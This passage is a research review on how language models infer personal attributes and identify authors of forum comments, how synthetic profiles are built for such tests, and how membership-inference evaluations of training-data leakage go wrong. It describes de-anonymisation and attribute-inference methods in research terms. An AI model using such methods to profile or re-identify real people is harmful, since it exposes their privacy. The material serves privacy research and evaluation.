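Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking to Recall*, compared the same models with reasoning switched on and off, so the stored knowledge was identical in both conditions. Most of the factual questions required a single fact and no deduction, such as the year someone entered a hall of fame. Reasoning raised the share of correct answers for all three models tested. Multi-step questions did not benefit more than simple ones, although there were too few of them for a precise comparison.

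The researchers identified two causes, one of which is additional computation. They replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning with the sentence "Let me think." repeated until it was equally long. This filler contains no information, but it raised accuracy on one set of questions to 26.2%, from 20.6% without reasoning. A single copy of the sentence helped less, which indicates that the length mattered. Beyond about 2,000 tokens, more filler made the results worse.

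The other cause is that recalling related facts makes the answer easier to retrieve. The model gave a wrong name when asked for the tenth king of Nepal without reasoning. With reasoning, it listed the kings in order and reached the right one. It also answered correctly with reasoning off when the researchers gave it this list with the answer removed. Across the question sets, lists of recalled facts helped more than meaningless text of similar length.

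A reasoning trace can therefore appear to identify an author from clues in the text while helping the model recall its training data. For example, a trace might link a comment's mention of a hook turn to a Melbourne forum, list some of the forum's regulars and arrive at the right username, which would come from the training data.

Invented facts have the opposite effect. On the same questions, 41.4% of answers were correct when all the checkable facts in the reasoning were true, and 26.4% when at least one was false. Part of this gap arises because hard questions lead to both more false facts and more wrong answers, but a smaller gap remained when the researchers compared answers to the same question.

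### Faint memories benefit most

In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia to investigate which facts reasoning helps to retrieve. They counted a fact as stored if the model could supply it when given the passage that originally preceded it, and as known if the model could also answer differently worded questions about it, in both directions. The strongest models had stored 95% to 98% of the facts but could not directly recall about a quarter to a third of them.

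By thinking, models trained to reason recovered 40% to 65% of the facts they had stored but could not access directly, and only 5% to 20% of those they had not stored. Thinking helped most with obscure facts. It improved Gemini 3 Pro's recall of stored facts by 20.1 percentage points on the least-visited Wikipedia pages and by 11.3 points on the most-visited.

Thinking also helped more with reverse questions, which ask for what came first in the original text. Author identification may be a task of this kind, since a username usually appears above the comment. Models that could not produce the answer to a reverse question could often pick it from a list. This may be one reason the list of ICML reviewers raised Fable 5.2's score so much, though a list also rules out wrong names.

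Desai and colleagues found a similar pattern for people. They ran models at different effort levels on 442 comments from 216 Reddit accounts and grouped the accounts by familiarity rating. The table shows the share of correct answers.

| Familiarity rating | Fable 5.2, lowest effort | Fable 5.2, highest effort | Opus 5.5, lowest effort | Opus 5.5, highest effort |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0–0.5 | 0.0% | 7.7% | 0.0% | 0.5% |
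| 0.75–1.5 | 8.0% | 38.2% | 11.2% | 33.6% |
| 1.75–2.5 | 69.7% | 84.9% | 61.0% | 76.0% |
| 2.75–3 | 88.1% | 89.0% | 76.0% | 87.8% |

The largest gains were on accounts that the models knew slightly. This fits the interpretation of Desai and colleagues that reasoning retrieves faint memories. Fable 5.2's accuracy rose from 8.4% to 44.2% in this group, but the evidence is thin because only 19 of these accounts had valid answers at both settings.

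The pattern is also partly arithmetic, since a model that is already right 88% of the time has little room to improve. Opus 5.5 actually removed a larger share of its errors on very familiar accounts (about half) than on slightly familiar ones (about a quarter). The result for unfamiliar accounts is more robust, because the models had the most room to improve there and improved little.

A model may not recall everything it has stored, even at the highest setting. Ma and Hewitt (2026), in *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, found that by default, reasoning models do not reason in the way that best supports recall. Explicitly telling them to think step by step improved recall, as did further training. A model that fails to name someone may therefore succeed with a better prompt.

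### What is left of the argument

Extra reasoning should help a model whether it infers a match from the evidence or retrieves a faint memory of the person. The gains that Lermen and colleagues measured are therefore weak evidence against memorisation, but it does not follow that memorisation explains their results. The studies of recall used encyclopaedic facts, not usernames, and Desai and colleagues tested a different task, naming an author. That task requires a stored name, so reasoning could hardly have helped with unknown accounts. A model can link two profiles without a stored name because both are in the prompt. For example, a careful reader could match two profiles of a stranger if both mentioned the same small employer and unusual hobby.

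Some details of the LinkedIn test fit this explanation. The choice between low and high effort affected only the last step, in which GPT-5.2 judged a pair that another model had already selected. High effort made no difference at 90% precision and helped only when almost every match had to be right. It seems to have helped by making the model check doubtful pairs more carefully, though remembered facts about a user could also help with that.

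In the film test, the share of users matched at 90% precision rose from 3.1% for those with one film in common between the two halves to 48.1% for those with ten or more. A model that matched users by comparing the two halves would produce this result. Prior training could also contribute to the rise, because people who discuss more films also post more, so a model is more likely to have trained on their comments.

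Memorisation is thus plausibly not the whole explanation, but the effort comparison does not establish this. A better test would repeat the comparison on accounts whose owners first wrote online after the model's release. The model could not have stored anything about these people, so if high effort still helped, the model would have to be using the profiles.

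## Invented people and synthetic texts

Researchers who need subjects absent from a model's training data can invent them and have a language model write their comments, rather than look for real people who are new to the internet. Invented people have no old posts, and no other web page mentions them. The researchers also know each subject's age, city and occupation before any comments are written.

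Yukhymenko, Staab and colleagues used this design to build SynthPAI, described in *A Synthetic Dataset for Personal Attribute Inference* (2024). They wanted a dataset anyone could use, because privacy law and ethics had kept real ones such as PersonalReddit unpublished.

### Building SynthPAI

The researchers simulated a forum like Reddit. Each user was an agent, a language model with instructions to play one invented person.

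1. GPT-4 generated 300 profiles from a few handwritten examples. Each profile specifies the eight traits that PersonalReddit covers, and the researchers checked the profiles for variety and consistency.
2. GPT-4 added a description of how someone with that profile would probably write.
3. A model opened each thread with a question on a topic from forums where people tend to reveal personal details. Each agent then answered whether its character would want to join in.
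4. Over several rounds, the software picked agents at random and gave each one a comment to reply to, along with the conversation leading up to it.
5. The agent summarised the discussion, compared its draft with the style description, and wrote a reply. Its instructions were to reflect the profile strongly without stating any trait outright. Some agents could also disagree with earlier comments, because chat models tend to be too agreeable.
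6. GPT-4 tagged each comment with the traits a reader could infer from it. The researchers then reviewed every comment by hand, corrected the tags and rated their difficulty from 1 to 5.

This produced 7,823 comments in 103 threads. The average profile has 26 comments, and half the comments are no longer than 69 characters. The researchers repaired 23 comments that contained gibberish or stray code.

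The researchers combined the 4,730 tags that remained after the review into labels for whole profiles. They kept a label only if the human reader's conclusion matched the trait in the original profile, which happened in 83% of cases and left 1,110 labels.

This filter ensures that every label is true and supported by the text. But it also removes people whose comments give a false impression, such as a 60-year-old who writes like a student. Real forums have such users, so SynthPAI may understate how often a model draws a plausible but wrong conclusion.

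### Real or synthetic?

To test how realistic the synthetic comments were, the researchers showed 40 people individual comments and asked whether a person or a language model had written each one. They used 500 comments from SynthPAI and 500 from Reddit, all at least five words long, and two participants judged each comment. Of the 2,000 judgements, 51.9% were correct, barely better than guessing. Participants thought a person had written 83% of the real comments and 79% of the synthetic ones.

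The result shows that individual comments look natural, but it is weaker evidence about whole profiles, which are what a model receives in an attribute-inference test. Someone who read 26 comments by the same invented person might notice that the hints were unusually frequent or consistent.

### Accuracy on invented and real users

Yukhymenko and colleagues then repeated Staab and colleagues' main experiments with 18 models. GPT-4 again scored highest, with 76% of its first guesses correct, compared with 85.5% on PersonalReddit. The other models' scores were also about ten points lower, and their ranking stayed the same.

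| Trait | GPT-4 on SynthPAI | GPT-4 on PersonalReddit |
|---|---:|---:|
| Sex | 92.8% | 97.8% |
| Place of birth | 88.0% | 92.7% |
| Location | 80.0% | 86.2% |
| Relationship status | 79.2% | 91.5% |
| Occupation | 73.9% | 71.6% |
| Education | 73.0% | 67.8% |
| Age | 69.4% | 78.3% |
| Income | 66.7% | 62.5% |

About half of the ten-point gap between the PersonalReddit and SynthPAI scores comes from the mix of traits. If SynthPAI had the same share of labels for each trait as PersonalReddit, which has many easy labels for sex, GPT-4 would score about 80.5%. Yukhymenko and colleagues attribute the lower accuracy mainly to their instruction not to state traits outright, since real users sometimes give their age, location and income in a single post. The gap therefore should not be read as the contribution of memory to the PersonalReddit score.

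The comparison helps with a question that PersonalReddit left open: whether GPT-4 could have recalled some of the real users instead of inferring their traits. It could not have recalled SynthPAI's invented people, yet it inferred most of their traits. After a commercial tool had masked the SynthPAI comments, GPT-4 still got about half of the locations right, close to the 55% it had achieved on masked comments by real users. Inference alone can therefore produce scores of roughly this size.

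### The 525 earlier examples

Staab and colleagues had already released a smaller synthetic set in place of PersonalReddit, generated from conversations between two chatbots. One chatbot told a short personal story and asked a question designed to draw out a particular trait, and the other answered as one of 40 invented people. The researchers wrote separate instructions for each combination of the eight traits and five difficulty levels. They generated more than 1,000 answers, corrected the difficulty ratings, and discarded answers that did not reveal the intended trait, which left 525.

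GPT-4 inferred the trait correctly in 73.7% of these examples. Unlike in the PersonalReddit test, it also saw the question the invented person was answering. The table compares the results by difficulty, and its PersonalReddit figures cover only location, age, occupation, place of birth and income.

| Difficulty | GPT-4 on the 525 examples | GPT-4 on PersonalReddit (five traits) |
|---|---:|---:|
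| 1 (easiest) | 94.7% | 85.0% |
| 2 | 75.2% | 78.2% |
| 3 | 68.0% | 77.9% |
| 4 | 67.3% | 84.2% |
| 5 (hardest) | 64.7% | 69.2% |

The largest difference is at level 4. For real users, labels at this level often depend on an obscure fact, such as where people drink a certain local drink. Human annotators had to look up such facts, but GPT-4 had often learned them in training. Its accuracy did not rise at level 4 on the synthetic examples, possibly because invented people mention fewer obscure local details. The evidence is weak because the level 4 figure for real users is based on only 38 labels.

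Yukhymenko and colleagues created SynthPAI to improve on these examples, which they considered unlike real forum posts in setting and style. Some details of real users may also have carried over into the examples, because Staab and colleagues included a PersonalReddit comment in the instructions as a model to follow where a suitable one existed.

### An invented world

Invented facts can also show whether a model is using the text it is given. In *STAMP*, Tian, Bhattacharjee and colleagues (2026) tested a method that disguises a text by randomly replacing words before it leaves the user's device. To see how much useful information remained, they had GPT-4o mini answer questions about disguised passages from SQuAD, a public reading-comprehension benchmark.

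The model had probably trained on SQuAD and could answer some questions from memory even when the relevant words were gone. The method would seem to preserve information that it had destroyed. The researchers therefore had GPT-4 write a replacement, Fantasy SQuAD. Each paragraph describes a fictional event, city or species with invented names and comes with five questions that can be answered only from that paragraph. The paper gives no separate score for Fantasy SQuAD, so it doesn't show how much memory had affected the original results.

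A test of attribute inference can use an invented person but not an invented world, because the clues have to refer to real places and customs, such as Melbourne and its hook turns.

### Subjects built from census records

Krčo, Yao and colleagues (2026) based the subjects in *RAT-Bench*, a benchmark for tools that anonymise text, on real population data. They argue that fully synthetic profiles, including SynthPAI's, can't show how identifiable someone remains after anonymisation, because nobody knows how many real people share the same traits. Counting the details a tool has removed treats a birth date and a person's sex equally, even though a birth date narrows the search far more.

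The researchers start with a record from a public sample of US census survey data and pick five of nine traits, such as state, birth date and occupation. They use the record only if these five would identify the person with an estimated probability above 90%. They then invent a matching name, address, phone number and other direct identifiers, and choose one to include. They use GPT-4.1 to turn the details into a medical consultation, a meeting or a conversation with a chatbot. The details are stated plainly, disguised with slang or unusual formatting, or only implied. The implied versions leave out direct identifiers, because something like a phone number is hard to imply.

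After a tool anonymises the text, GPT-4.1 tries to recover the details. A subject counts as re-identified if the model recovers a direct identifier, or if the traits it guesses correctly give a better than one-in-five chance of picking out the right person in the US population. The table shows the share of 100 subjects re-identified in each version.

| Anonymisation tool | Stated plainly | Disguised | Implied |
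|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 100% | 98% | 32% |
| Microsoft Presidio | 41% | 77% | 30% |
| Microsoft Azure | 22% | 33% | 21% |
| GPT-4.1 with Anthropic's prompt | 26% | 58% | 19% |
| Average of all tools tested | 44% | 69% | 28% |

Azure did well partly because it also deleted a lot of harmless text. For implied details, most tools made little difference.

These figures estimate the risk from the text alone. A model trained on articles about a real patient might recognise that person from fewer details, and a test on invented patients can't measure this.

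### Clues that a model planted

The main weakness of synthetic texts is that a language model chose the clues. In SynthPAI, GPT-4 described how a person of a given age, sex and occupation would probably write, and the agent followed that description. A model that shares GPT-4's stereotypes can infer the profile from the style, but it may do worse on a real person who doesn't fit them.

The instructions also encourage the chatbot to pack in an unnatural number of clues. For the 525 examples, Staab and colleagues told it to give specific, personal answers and added, "Do not be vague or generic." *Stop Tracking Me! Proactive Defense Against Attribute Inference Attack in LLMs* discusses a comment like this, apparently from a synthetic set. The writer buys hair clippers for 100 Swiss francs, complains about what barbers charge in Zürich, praises Swiss living, and mentions having a high income,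 where a real user might well have mentioned only the clippers.

A model could have an advantage on texts it wrote itself. In RAT-Bench, GPT-4.1 both writes the texts and attacks them. Even without anonymisation, it re-identified only 32% of subjects from implied details, so its own hints were not always easy for it to use. Testing an attacker from another developer would show whether GPT-4.1 has an advantage. The SynthPAI results are some evidence against such an advantage, because GPT-4's score fell about as much as other models' scores, even though the clues were based on GPT-4's own profiles. All of the models could still have benefited from stereotypes they share.

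The invented population is also skewed. SynthPAI's 300 people include nine university professors and at least five museum curators, but only one farmer and one construction worker. RAT-Bench avoids this problem for the traits it takes from the census, though the way its subjects talk about those traits still comes from a model.

### Sharing the data

Synthetic datasets are far easier to share than real ones because nobody has to consent to the use of their comments and a leak exposes no one. Once a dataset is shared, other researchers can check its labels and rerun the test. SynthPAI and RAT-Bench are both available online.

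Publishing synthetic texts also makes contamination likely, and a later model could then memorise details about an invented person just as it does about a real one. The scores so far show no obvious sign of this. *Stop Tracking Me!* reports that Gemini 2.5 Pro, released after SynthPAI, scored 67.5% on that dataset, less than GPT-4 had scored in 2024. A model that had memorised many of the labels should have done better. But the two studies may have scored answers differently, and a few memorised labels would be hard to notice.

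Encrypting the file would reduce the risk of contamination. Researchers can also generate a new set of people for each new model, since the SynthPAI code is public. Changing the generating model and the prompts too would be safer, because a model trained on the old set might have learned how its profiles relate to its comments, which would help it with new people from the same source.

### Checks against real comments

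Some studies use both synthetic and real data to see whether their findings carry over. *AccretionLink* (Alpay and Alpay, 2026) examines an attacker who can't change a person's posts but can choose which of them a profiling model reads. On SynthPAI, this selection turned 6 of 109 correct conclusions into confident errors. On 142 real Twitter profiles, it caused no such errors but slightly improved the model's overall accuracy, as it had on the synthetic profiles. The paper describes the check on real profiles as exploratory.

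*Stop Tracking Me!* made a similar comparison while testing a defence that rewrites a user's comments to hide personal traits and, for open models, adds a string of text that makes the model refuse to guess. The researchers used the 525 examples and SynthPAI, then gathered and hand-labelled Reddit comments. The table shows how often models inferred the correct trait with no defence.

| Model | 525 examples | SynthPAI | Real Reddit comments |
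|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama 2 7B | 53.7% | 44.9% | 44.3% |
| Llama 2 13B | 56.2% | 44.6% | 62.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57.1% | 54.5% | 61.4% |
| GPT-3.5 | 67.6% | 57.1% | 65.7% |
| GPT-4o | 71.2% | 70.6% | 78.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 68.4% | 67.5% | 72.9% |

The main finding also held for real comments. Rewriting reduced GPT-4o's accuracy from 70.6% to 33.9% on SynthPAI and from 78.6% to 30.0% on the real Reddit comments. An older defence, included for comparison, lowered GPT-3.5's accuracy on SynthPAI from 57.1% to 47.7%, but accuracy on the Reddit comments rose from 65.7% to 72.9%.

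The real dataset is probably too small to show whether such differences are meaningful. The paper doesn't give the dataset's size, but every percentage is a multiple of one seventieth, which suggests about 70 labels. GPT-4o's score of 78.6% would then have a margin of error of roughly ten percentage points, which is larger than its lead over the SynthPAI score.

The researchers gathered the comments for this study, but the comments may have been old. The paper gives no dates for them and mentions no rule excluding posts from before the models' release. It says the collection followed the method of Staab and colleagues, who used comments from 2012 to early 2016. The hand-made labels were new, but the models could have trained on the comments and on everything else these users had posted. GPT-4o's higher score on the real comments could therefore reflect recall, more explicit disclosures by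 real people, or chance.

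## Held-out records in tests of training-data leakage

Texts written after a model's release are useful for testing attribute inference, but they can produce a false result in a membership inference test. If researchers use them as non-members, the training texts they are compared with are all older, so a method can score well just by telling old texts from new ones.

### What a membership score measures

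Researchers call membership-inference methods attacks because an outsider could use them to learn, for example, whether a patient's record was in a medical model's training data. An attack calculates a score for each record *x*. The simplest score is the loss *L*(*x*; *M*), the average negative log-probability that the model *M* assigns to the tokens of *x*. A low loss counts as a sign that *x* was in the training data.

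Simple or repetitive texts have a low loss under almost any model, and some attacks adjust for this. The reference attack subtracts the loss under a second model *R*, so the score is *L*(*x*; *M*) − *L*(*x*; *R*). The zlib attack divides the loss by the text's zlib-compressed size.

The usual measure of an attack's success is the AUC, where 0.5 is chance. Because the AUC averages over all records, it can obscure an attack that is reliable for only a few of them. Researchers therefore also report the share of members an attack identifies while wrongly flagging only 1% or 5% of non-members.

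These measures are informative about the model only if members and non-members come from the same distribution. In an extreme example from *CheckMIABench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), "The quick, brown fox jumps" is added to the start of every member. A program that looked for this phrase would score almost perfectly, even if the model held no information about its training texts.

### An example with 200 comments

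Suppose a researcher tests how well an attack detects comments from a Melbourne traffic forum in a model's training data, which ends in June 2026. The researcher uses 100 comments from 2024 as members and 100 from October 2026 as non-members.

A classifier that never queries the model could flag a comment as new if it mentions a date after June 2026 or a recent addition to the forum's vocabulary, such as the name of a new road tunnel. Say it flags 60 of the new comments and 5 of the old ones. In a random pair of one old and one new comment, there are three possibilities:

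- It flags only the new comment, which is correct, in 0.95 × 0.60 = 57% of pairs.
- It flags only the old comment, which is wrong, in 0.05 × 0.40 = 2% of pairs.
- It treats both comments alike in the remaining 41%, which count half.

The AUC, the share of such pairs ranked correctly, is 0.57 + 0.41/2 = 0.775, although the classifier has extracted nothing from the model.

An attack that does query the model can pick up the same difference. The model could not have learned the tunnel's name, so it assigns the name a low probability, which raises the loss on the new comments. This would happen even if the developer had excluded the forum from the training data. The researcher would see a high AUC and might conclude that the model leaks its training data. If later used on old comments, the attack would tend to label them "member", whether or not the model had trained on them.

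### How the error spread

According to the review *SoK* (Meeus, Shilov and colleagues, 2024), two research groups introduced benchmarks of this kind in 2023. One, WikiMIA, used Wikipedia event pages from before 2017 as members and pages from after the start of 2023 as non-members. Early results looked impressive, with AUCs of up to 0.88.

In *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024) then tested five attacks without the age difference. They used the Pythia models, which were trained on a public collection of texts called the Pile. They took members from the Pile's training set and non-members from its official test set. No attack reached an AUC of 0.6 on any source except GitHub, a site for sharing code.

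Replacing the Wikipedia non-members with articles from August 2023 or later, while still using members from before March 2020, raised the AUC of the reference attack on the largest model from 0.579 to 0.796. The model and the attack were the same, so the newer non-members explain the increase. The newer articles also shared less wording with the training data, which contained an average of 13.9% of their seven-token sequences, compared with over 30% for the original non-members.

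Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, showed how widespread the problem was. They built "blind" classifiers, which never query a model, for eight published datasets. On every dataset, a blind classifier beat the best published attack, though sometimes only slightly. On WikiMIA, with 5% of non-members wrongly flagged, the best attack caught 43.2% of members. At the same error rate, a rule based only on the latest date in the text caught 52.3%, and a bag-of-words classifier, which counts words and ignores their order, caught 94.7%.

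Meeus and colleagues independently ran a similar check. They trained a bag-of-words classifier on 80% of each dataset and tested it on the rest. The table compares their results with those of the best published attacks, as listed by Das and colleagues.

| Dataset | Best attack on a model, AUC | Bag of words, AUC | Some telling words |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| WikiMIA | 0.84 | 0.99 | 2014, 2022, 2023 |
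| BookMIA (copyrighted books) | 0.88 | 0.94 | didn, wasn, upon |
| Project Gutenberg (older books) | 0.86 | 0.997 | gutenberg, ebook, online |
| ArXiv (full research papers) | 0.68 | 0.69 | 2007, 2010, prove |

Removing the obvious clues still left detectable differences between members and non-members. Books in the Gutenberg dataset were matched by original publication date, but Project Gutenberg had changed the standard text it adds to each book. Even after Meeus and colleagues cut the first and last tenth of every book, the bag-of-words AUC was 0.89. On ArXivMIA, which contains only abstracts and therefore few dates, it was 0.60, apparently because research topics had changed.

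Because a blind classifier succeeds on these datasets, they can't show whether the attacks extracted anything from the models. By late 2024, researchers had used such datasets to evaluate at least ten new attacks. Meeus and colleagues, some of whom had created the Gutenberg and ArXiv datasets, tested five recent attacks on randomly split data and found that none did significantly better than chance.

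### Random splits and deduplication

The most direct fix is to hold out a random part of the data before training. The training texts and the held-out texts should then be about the same in age, topic and formatting. Meeus and colleagues confirmed this for seven parts of the Pile, where a bag-of-words classifier trained to tell the two groups apart had an AUC between 0.48 and 0.55, close to the chance level of 0.5.

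A random split doesn't prevent the same passage from appearing on both sides. News stories get reprinted and forum users quote each other, so a non-member may contain text the model has trained on. Researchers can remove such duplicates, but doing so after the split can create a new difference between the groups. Wang and colleagues illustrate this with two copies of a rare document. If both are in the training part, deduplicating it leaves one, but if both are in the test part and the researchers compare them only with the training data, both remain.

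Duan and colleagues also released a strictly filtered version of their data, which excluded non-members that shared more than 20% of their seven-token sequences with the training data. Meeus and colleagues found that this filter raised the bag-of-words AUC from 0.48 to 0.78 for medical papers and from 0.51 to 0.86 for GitHub, because the remaining non-members were unusual texts. A looser filter, which removed only non-members with more than 80% overlap in 13-token sequences, kept the AUC close to chance for every source except GitHub. The sound approach is to deduplicate the whole collection before splitting it, but this is impossible once a developer has trained the model.

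Overlap also makes it less clear what membership means. Duan and colleagues replaced a single random token in training texts and ran the loss attack again. At the thresholds they tested, it classified all the altered texts as non-members. A comment with one changed word can still reveal where its writer lives, so a negative result doesn't rule out that the model has learned the information in the text.

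### Tests for remaining differences

Researchers can check a split by training blind classifiers on it. An AUC well above 0.5 shows that the groups differ, but an AUC near 0.5 is weaker evidence that they match, because a better classifier might find a difference that word counts miss. *A Missing Testbed for LLM Pre-Training Membership Inference Attacks* (2025) therefore adds statistical tests meant to detect shifts that simpler checks miss. Its datasets, one of which covers Reddit, use uniform sampling and deduplication within and between the two groups.

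For models without a random split, Meeus and colleagues suggest comparing texts from just before and just after the cutoff. They used research papers from February and March 2023 for OpenLLaMA, a model with public training data. The bag-of-words AUC was 0.53, compared with 0.69 for papers from a wider range of dates. But even one month makes some difference. Das and colleagues found that papers from March were about 25 times more likely to contain "GPT-4" or a label used in submissions to a computer-vision conference. GPT-4's release and the conference deadline were both that month.

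Evaluators can also insert artificial sequences into the training data and hold similar ones out. The developers of CroissantLLM, an open model, did this with random-looking passages. An attack that used Llama 2 as its reference reached an AUC of 0.54 for passages that appeared 10 times and 0.70 for those that appeared 1,000 times. Such passages are easy to control, but they look nothing like most personal records, few of which appear 1,000 times.

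### CheckMIABench and OLMo-Detect

CheckMIABench gets a random split of texts from the order in which a model trained on them. Developers normally shuffle their data, so the texts a model trains on early should resemble those it trains on later. Wang and colleagues chose a checkpoint, a saved copy of the model's weights from partway through training, and counted texts used before it as members and those used after it as non-members. For the Pythia models, they chose step 97,000 of 143,000, near the end of the first pass through the data.

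Four blind checks gave AUCs between 0.49 and 0.51. Six published attacks on five models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters gave AUCs between 0.487 and 0.513, none significantly above chance. The method requires checkpoints and the exact training order, which developers of many models don't release. It also tests a model that hasn't finished training, although in this case the first pass through the training data was almost complete.

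*OLMo-Detect* covers later training stages as well and tests finished OLMo 2 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Its creators built the dataset in three steps:

1. They took candidate non-members from the same sources as the training data. Where the developers had applied a quality threshold, they chose texts just below it as non-members and just above it as members.
2. They kept only non-members with less than 20% of their 13-token sequences in the training data.
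3. They used an optimisation procedure to select members with similar word frequencies, lengths and, where available, dates.

A bag-of-words classifier scored between 0.48 and 0.52 on the nine types of data. The 15 attacks that needed no labelled examples had an average AUC of 0.58, and the best of them, the simple zlib method, averaged 0.68. Three attacks that learned from labelled examples did no better than zlib.

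The scores behind these averages vary widely by type of data. The more effective attacks averaged 0.86 on purpose-built mathematics problems and 0.59 on everything else. On two sets of users' chatbot conversations, which are closer to personal records, they scored 0.62 and 0.50. An attack that works on a mathematics benchmark may therefore be little help in detecting whether a model trained on someone's messages.

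The strict filter could still have made the non-members slightly unusual. The creators matched word frequencies, but the bag-of-words check doesn't account for word order, so it could miss a difference in longer phrases. Some of the AUCs may therefore be a little too high.

In a second version of the benchmark, the researchers kept the same non-members but chose members at random, without matching the two groups. This changed the AUC of some attacks by as much as 0.42, in both directions. On mathematical web pages, it raised the AUC of the loss-based attack by 0.29 and lowered that of the zlib attack by 0.31. A poorly matched comparison can therefore hide leakage as well as exaggerate it.

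### Models trained with and without a record

The attacks above might fail because they are weak, or because training on a text leaves little trace of it. To find out which, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, used an attack that requires much more computation. They trained over 4,000 reference models with 10 million to 1 billion parameters, each on a random half of a set of web texts, so about half of the relevant models had trained on any given record. The attack compares the target model's loss on the record with the losses of the models that trained on it and those that did not. Since the halves were random, the attack could not rely on differences in date or style between the texts used for training and those held out.

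With 128 reference models per attack and a single pass through the training data, the AUC ranged from 0.547 to 0.699 across model sizes, but larger models were not consistently easier to attack. Doubling the number of reference models to 256 made almost no difference. Repetition had a larger effect, raising the AUC from 0.620 to 0.744 when a 44-million-parameter model made two passes through half the data.

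Training therefore leaves some trace, but usually not enough to identify individual records reliably. *Exploring the limits of strong membership inference attacks on large language models*, a later version of the study, reports that many decisions about single records changed with random variation in training, which made them statistically indistinguishable from a coin flip. The researchers also found no correlation between an attack's success on a record and how easily they could extract that record from the model, so a low membership score doesn't guarantee that a model won't reproduce someone's details.

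*Hubble* also inserted documents at random. More recently, Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) did so in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* while repeating the official 50-billion-token middle stage of training for the 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2. They prepared 7,814 pairs of documents, matched by source, length and difficulty, and inserted one document from each pair, chosen at random. The official model had trained on the same data in the same order without the inserted documents, so it was an almost perfect reference.

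The main results cover 4,832 pairs of real documents that the model had not trained on before. With the official model as the reference, the attack reached an AUC of 0.767, but it caught only 3.8% of inserted documents while wrongly flagging 1% of the others. Better scoring, with separate thresholds for each source, raised this to 31.4%. A real attacker wouldn't have this reference, and attacks with no reference model stayed within 0.07 of chance.

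Training on a whole collection is much easier to detect than training on a single document. With 13 matched pairs, a statistical test at the usual 5% significance level would detect the insertion 80% of the time. Repeated documents are also easier to detect. The attack identified most of the research papers in the training data once they had appeared four to eight times.

The held-out partners were necessary because inserting research papers made the model better at predicting other research papers, including ones it had never trained on. The log-probability of these unseen papers rose by an average of 0.042 per token, and the inserted papers gained only 0.023 more than their partners. Anyone comparing the two models without matched non-members could have mistaken the general improvement for evidence of membership.

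### Private fine-tuning on data from pretraining

Membership tests also help researchers check methods meant to prevent leakage. One such method, differential privacy, guarantees that adding or removing one record changes the probability of any training outcome by at most a factor of *e*^ε, apart from a small allowance δ. Developers usually achieve this by limiting how much each record can change the weights and adding random noise to the updates.

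A smaller ε gives stronger protection. The factor is about 1.1 for ε = 0.1 and nearly 3,000 for ε = 8.

Developers often apply differential privacy only when they fine-tune a pretrained model on sensitive data. Suppose Melbourne's city council fine-tunes a model this way on residents' complaints, one of which its writer had already posted online. If the model memorised the post in pretraining, it may still reproduce the complaint, because the privacy guarantee limits only what the model learns from the council's copy.

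In *Benchmarking Empirical Privacy Protection for Adaptations of Large Language Models*, Marek, Rossi and colleagues (2026) tested how the relationship between pretraining and fine-tuning data affects leakage. They fine-tuned Pythia models on texts from the Pile's training set (exact overlap), on held-out texts from the same sources, and on unrelated texts. Their strongest attack used a reference model fine-tuned in the same way on a different part of the data. The table gives the attack's AUC for the 1-billion-parameter Pythia, averaged over four fine-tuning methods.

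| Fine-tuning data | Relation to pretraining data | No differential privacy | ε = 8 | ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| BookCorpus2, training part | Exact overlap | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.64 |
| BookCorpus2, held-out part | Same distribution | 1.00 | 0.77 | 0.65 |
| GitHub, held-out part | Same distribution | 1.00 | 0.81 | 0.67 |
| Enron emails, held-out part | Same distribution | 1.00 | 0.77 | 0.60 |
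| SAMSum (chat dialogues) | Unrelated | 0.97 | 0.78 | 0.59 |
| German Wikipedia | Unrelated | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.63 |

The two parts of BookCorpus2 provide the best-controlled comparison because their texts come from the same source. The attack detected fine-tuning on both parts about equally well, so earlier exposure to the texts made almost no difference to its success.

Marek and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning data leak more when they resemble the pretraining data. The averages at ε = 8 support this, with 0.78 for the four related datasets and 0.73 for the two unrelated ones, SAMSum and German Wikipedia. But SAMSum scored slightly higher than either part of BookCorpus2, a related dataset, so the gap comes from German Wikipedia. The gap also reversed when the researchers fine-tuned only the model's last layer, with 0.87 for the unrelated data and 0.70 for the related data. Because the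 datasets also differ in language, genre and length, the evidence that similarity itself raises the risk is fairly weak.

The AUCs in the table measure leakage from fine-tuning, not from pretraining. In a separate test, the researchers counted the pretraining passages that the model could still reproduce after private fine-tuning. With most methods, the count often stayed above 460. One method, which trains only a short prefix to the model's input, lowered it to about 430 at ε = 0.1.

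Marek and colleagues therefore propose auditing both stages together. In their formal version, one coin flip determines whether a record enters the pretraining data, and another determines whether it enters the fine-tuning data. An ordinary audit of fine-tuning measures only the effect of the second flip. For the commuter, the relevant comparison is between a model trained on the complaint at both stages and one never trained on it.

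### When an attribute-inference score falls on newer texts

The same problem arises when researchers use post-release texts to estimate how much contamination raised an earlier score. Suppose a model infers the home city of 80% of users from comments written in 2024, but of only 65% from comments written after its release. The model may have memorized information about some of the users in the 2024 sample. But the newer comments may also be shorter, contain fewer clues, or mention streets and events absent from the model's training data.

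Before attributing the fall to contamination, the researchers need an earlier set that matches the newer one. Both sets should come from the same forums and have similar lengths, numbers of comments per user and mixes of cities. The researchers should label both in the same way and check whether a blind classifier can tell them apart. They should also leave out texts written between the model's knowledge cutoff and its release, because the model may have trained on some of them. This often leaves a gap of several months between the sets, and Das and colleagues could detect differences after only one month.

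An older model can provide a further check. A model released before 2024 can't have trained on either set, so a fall in its score must have another cause. If its score drops from 70% to 60%, the change in difficulty explains 10 of the 15 points the newer model lost, which leaves five. Even these may not come from memory of the users, because the newer model has general knowledge of Melbourne in 2024, such as recently opened stations, that the older one lacks. This knowledge helps it with the 2024 comments even if it has never trained on them.

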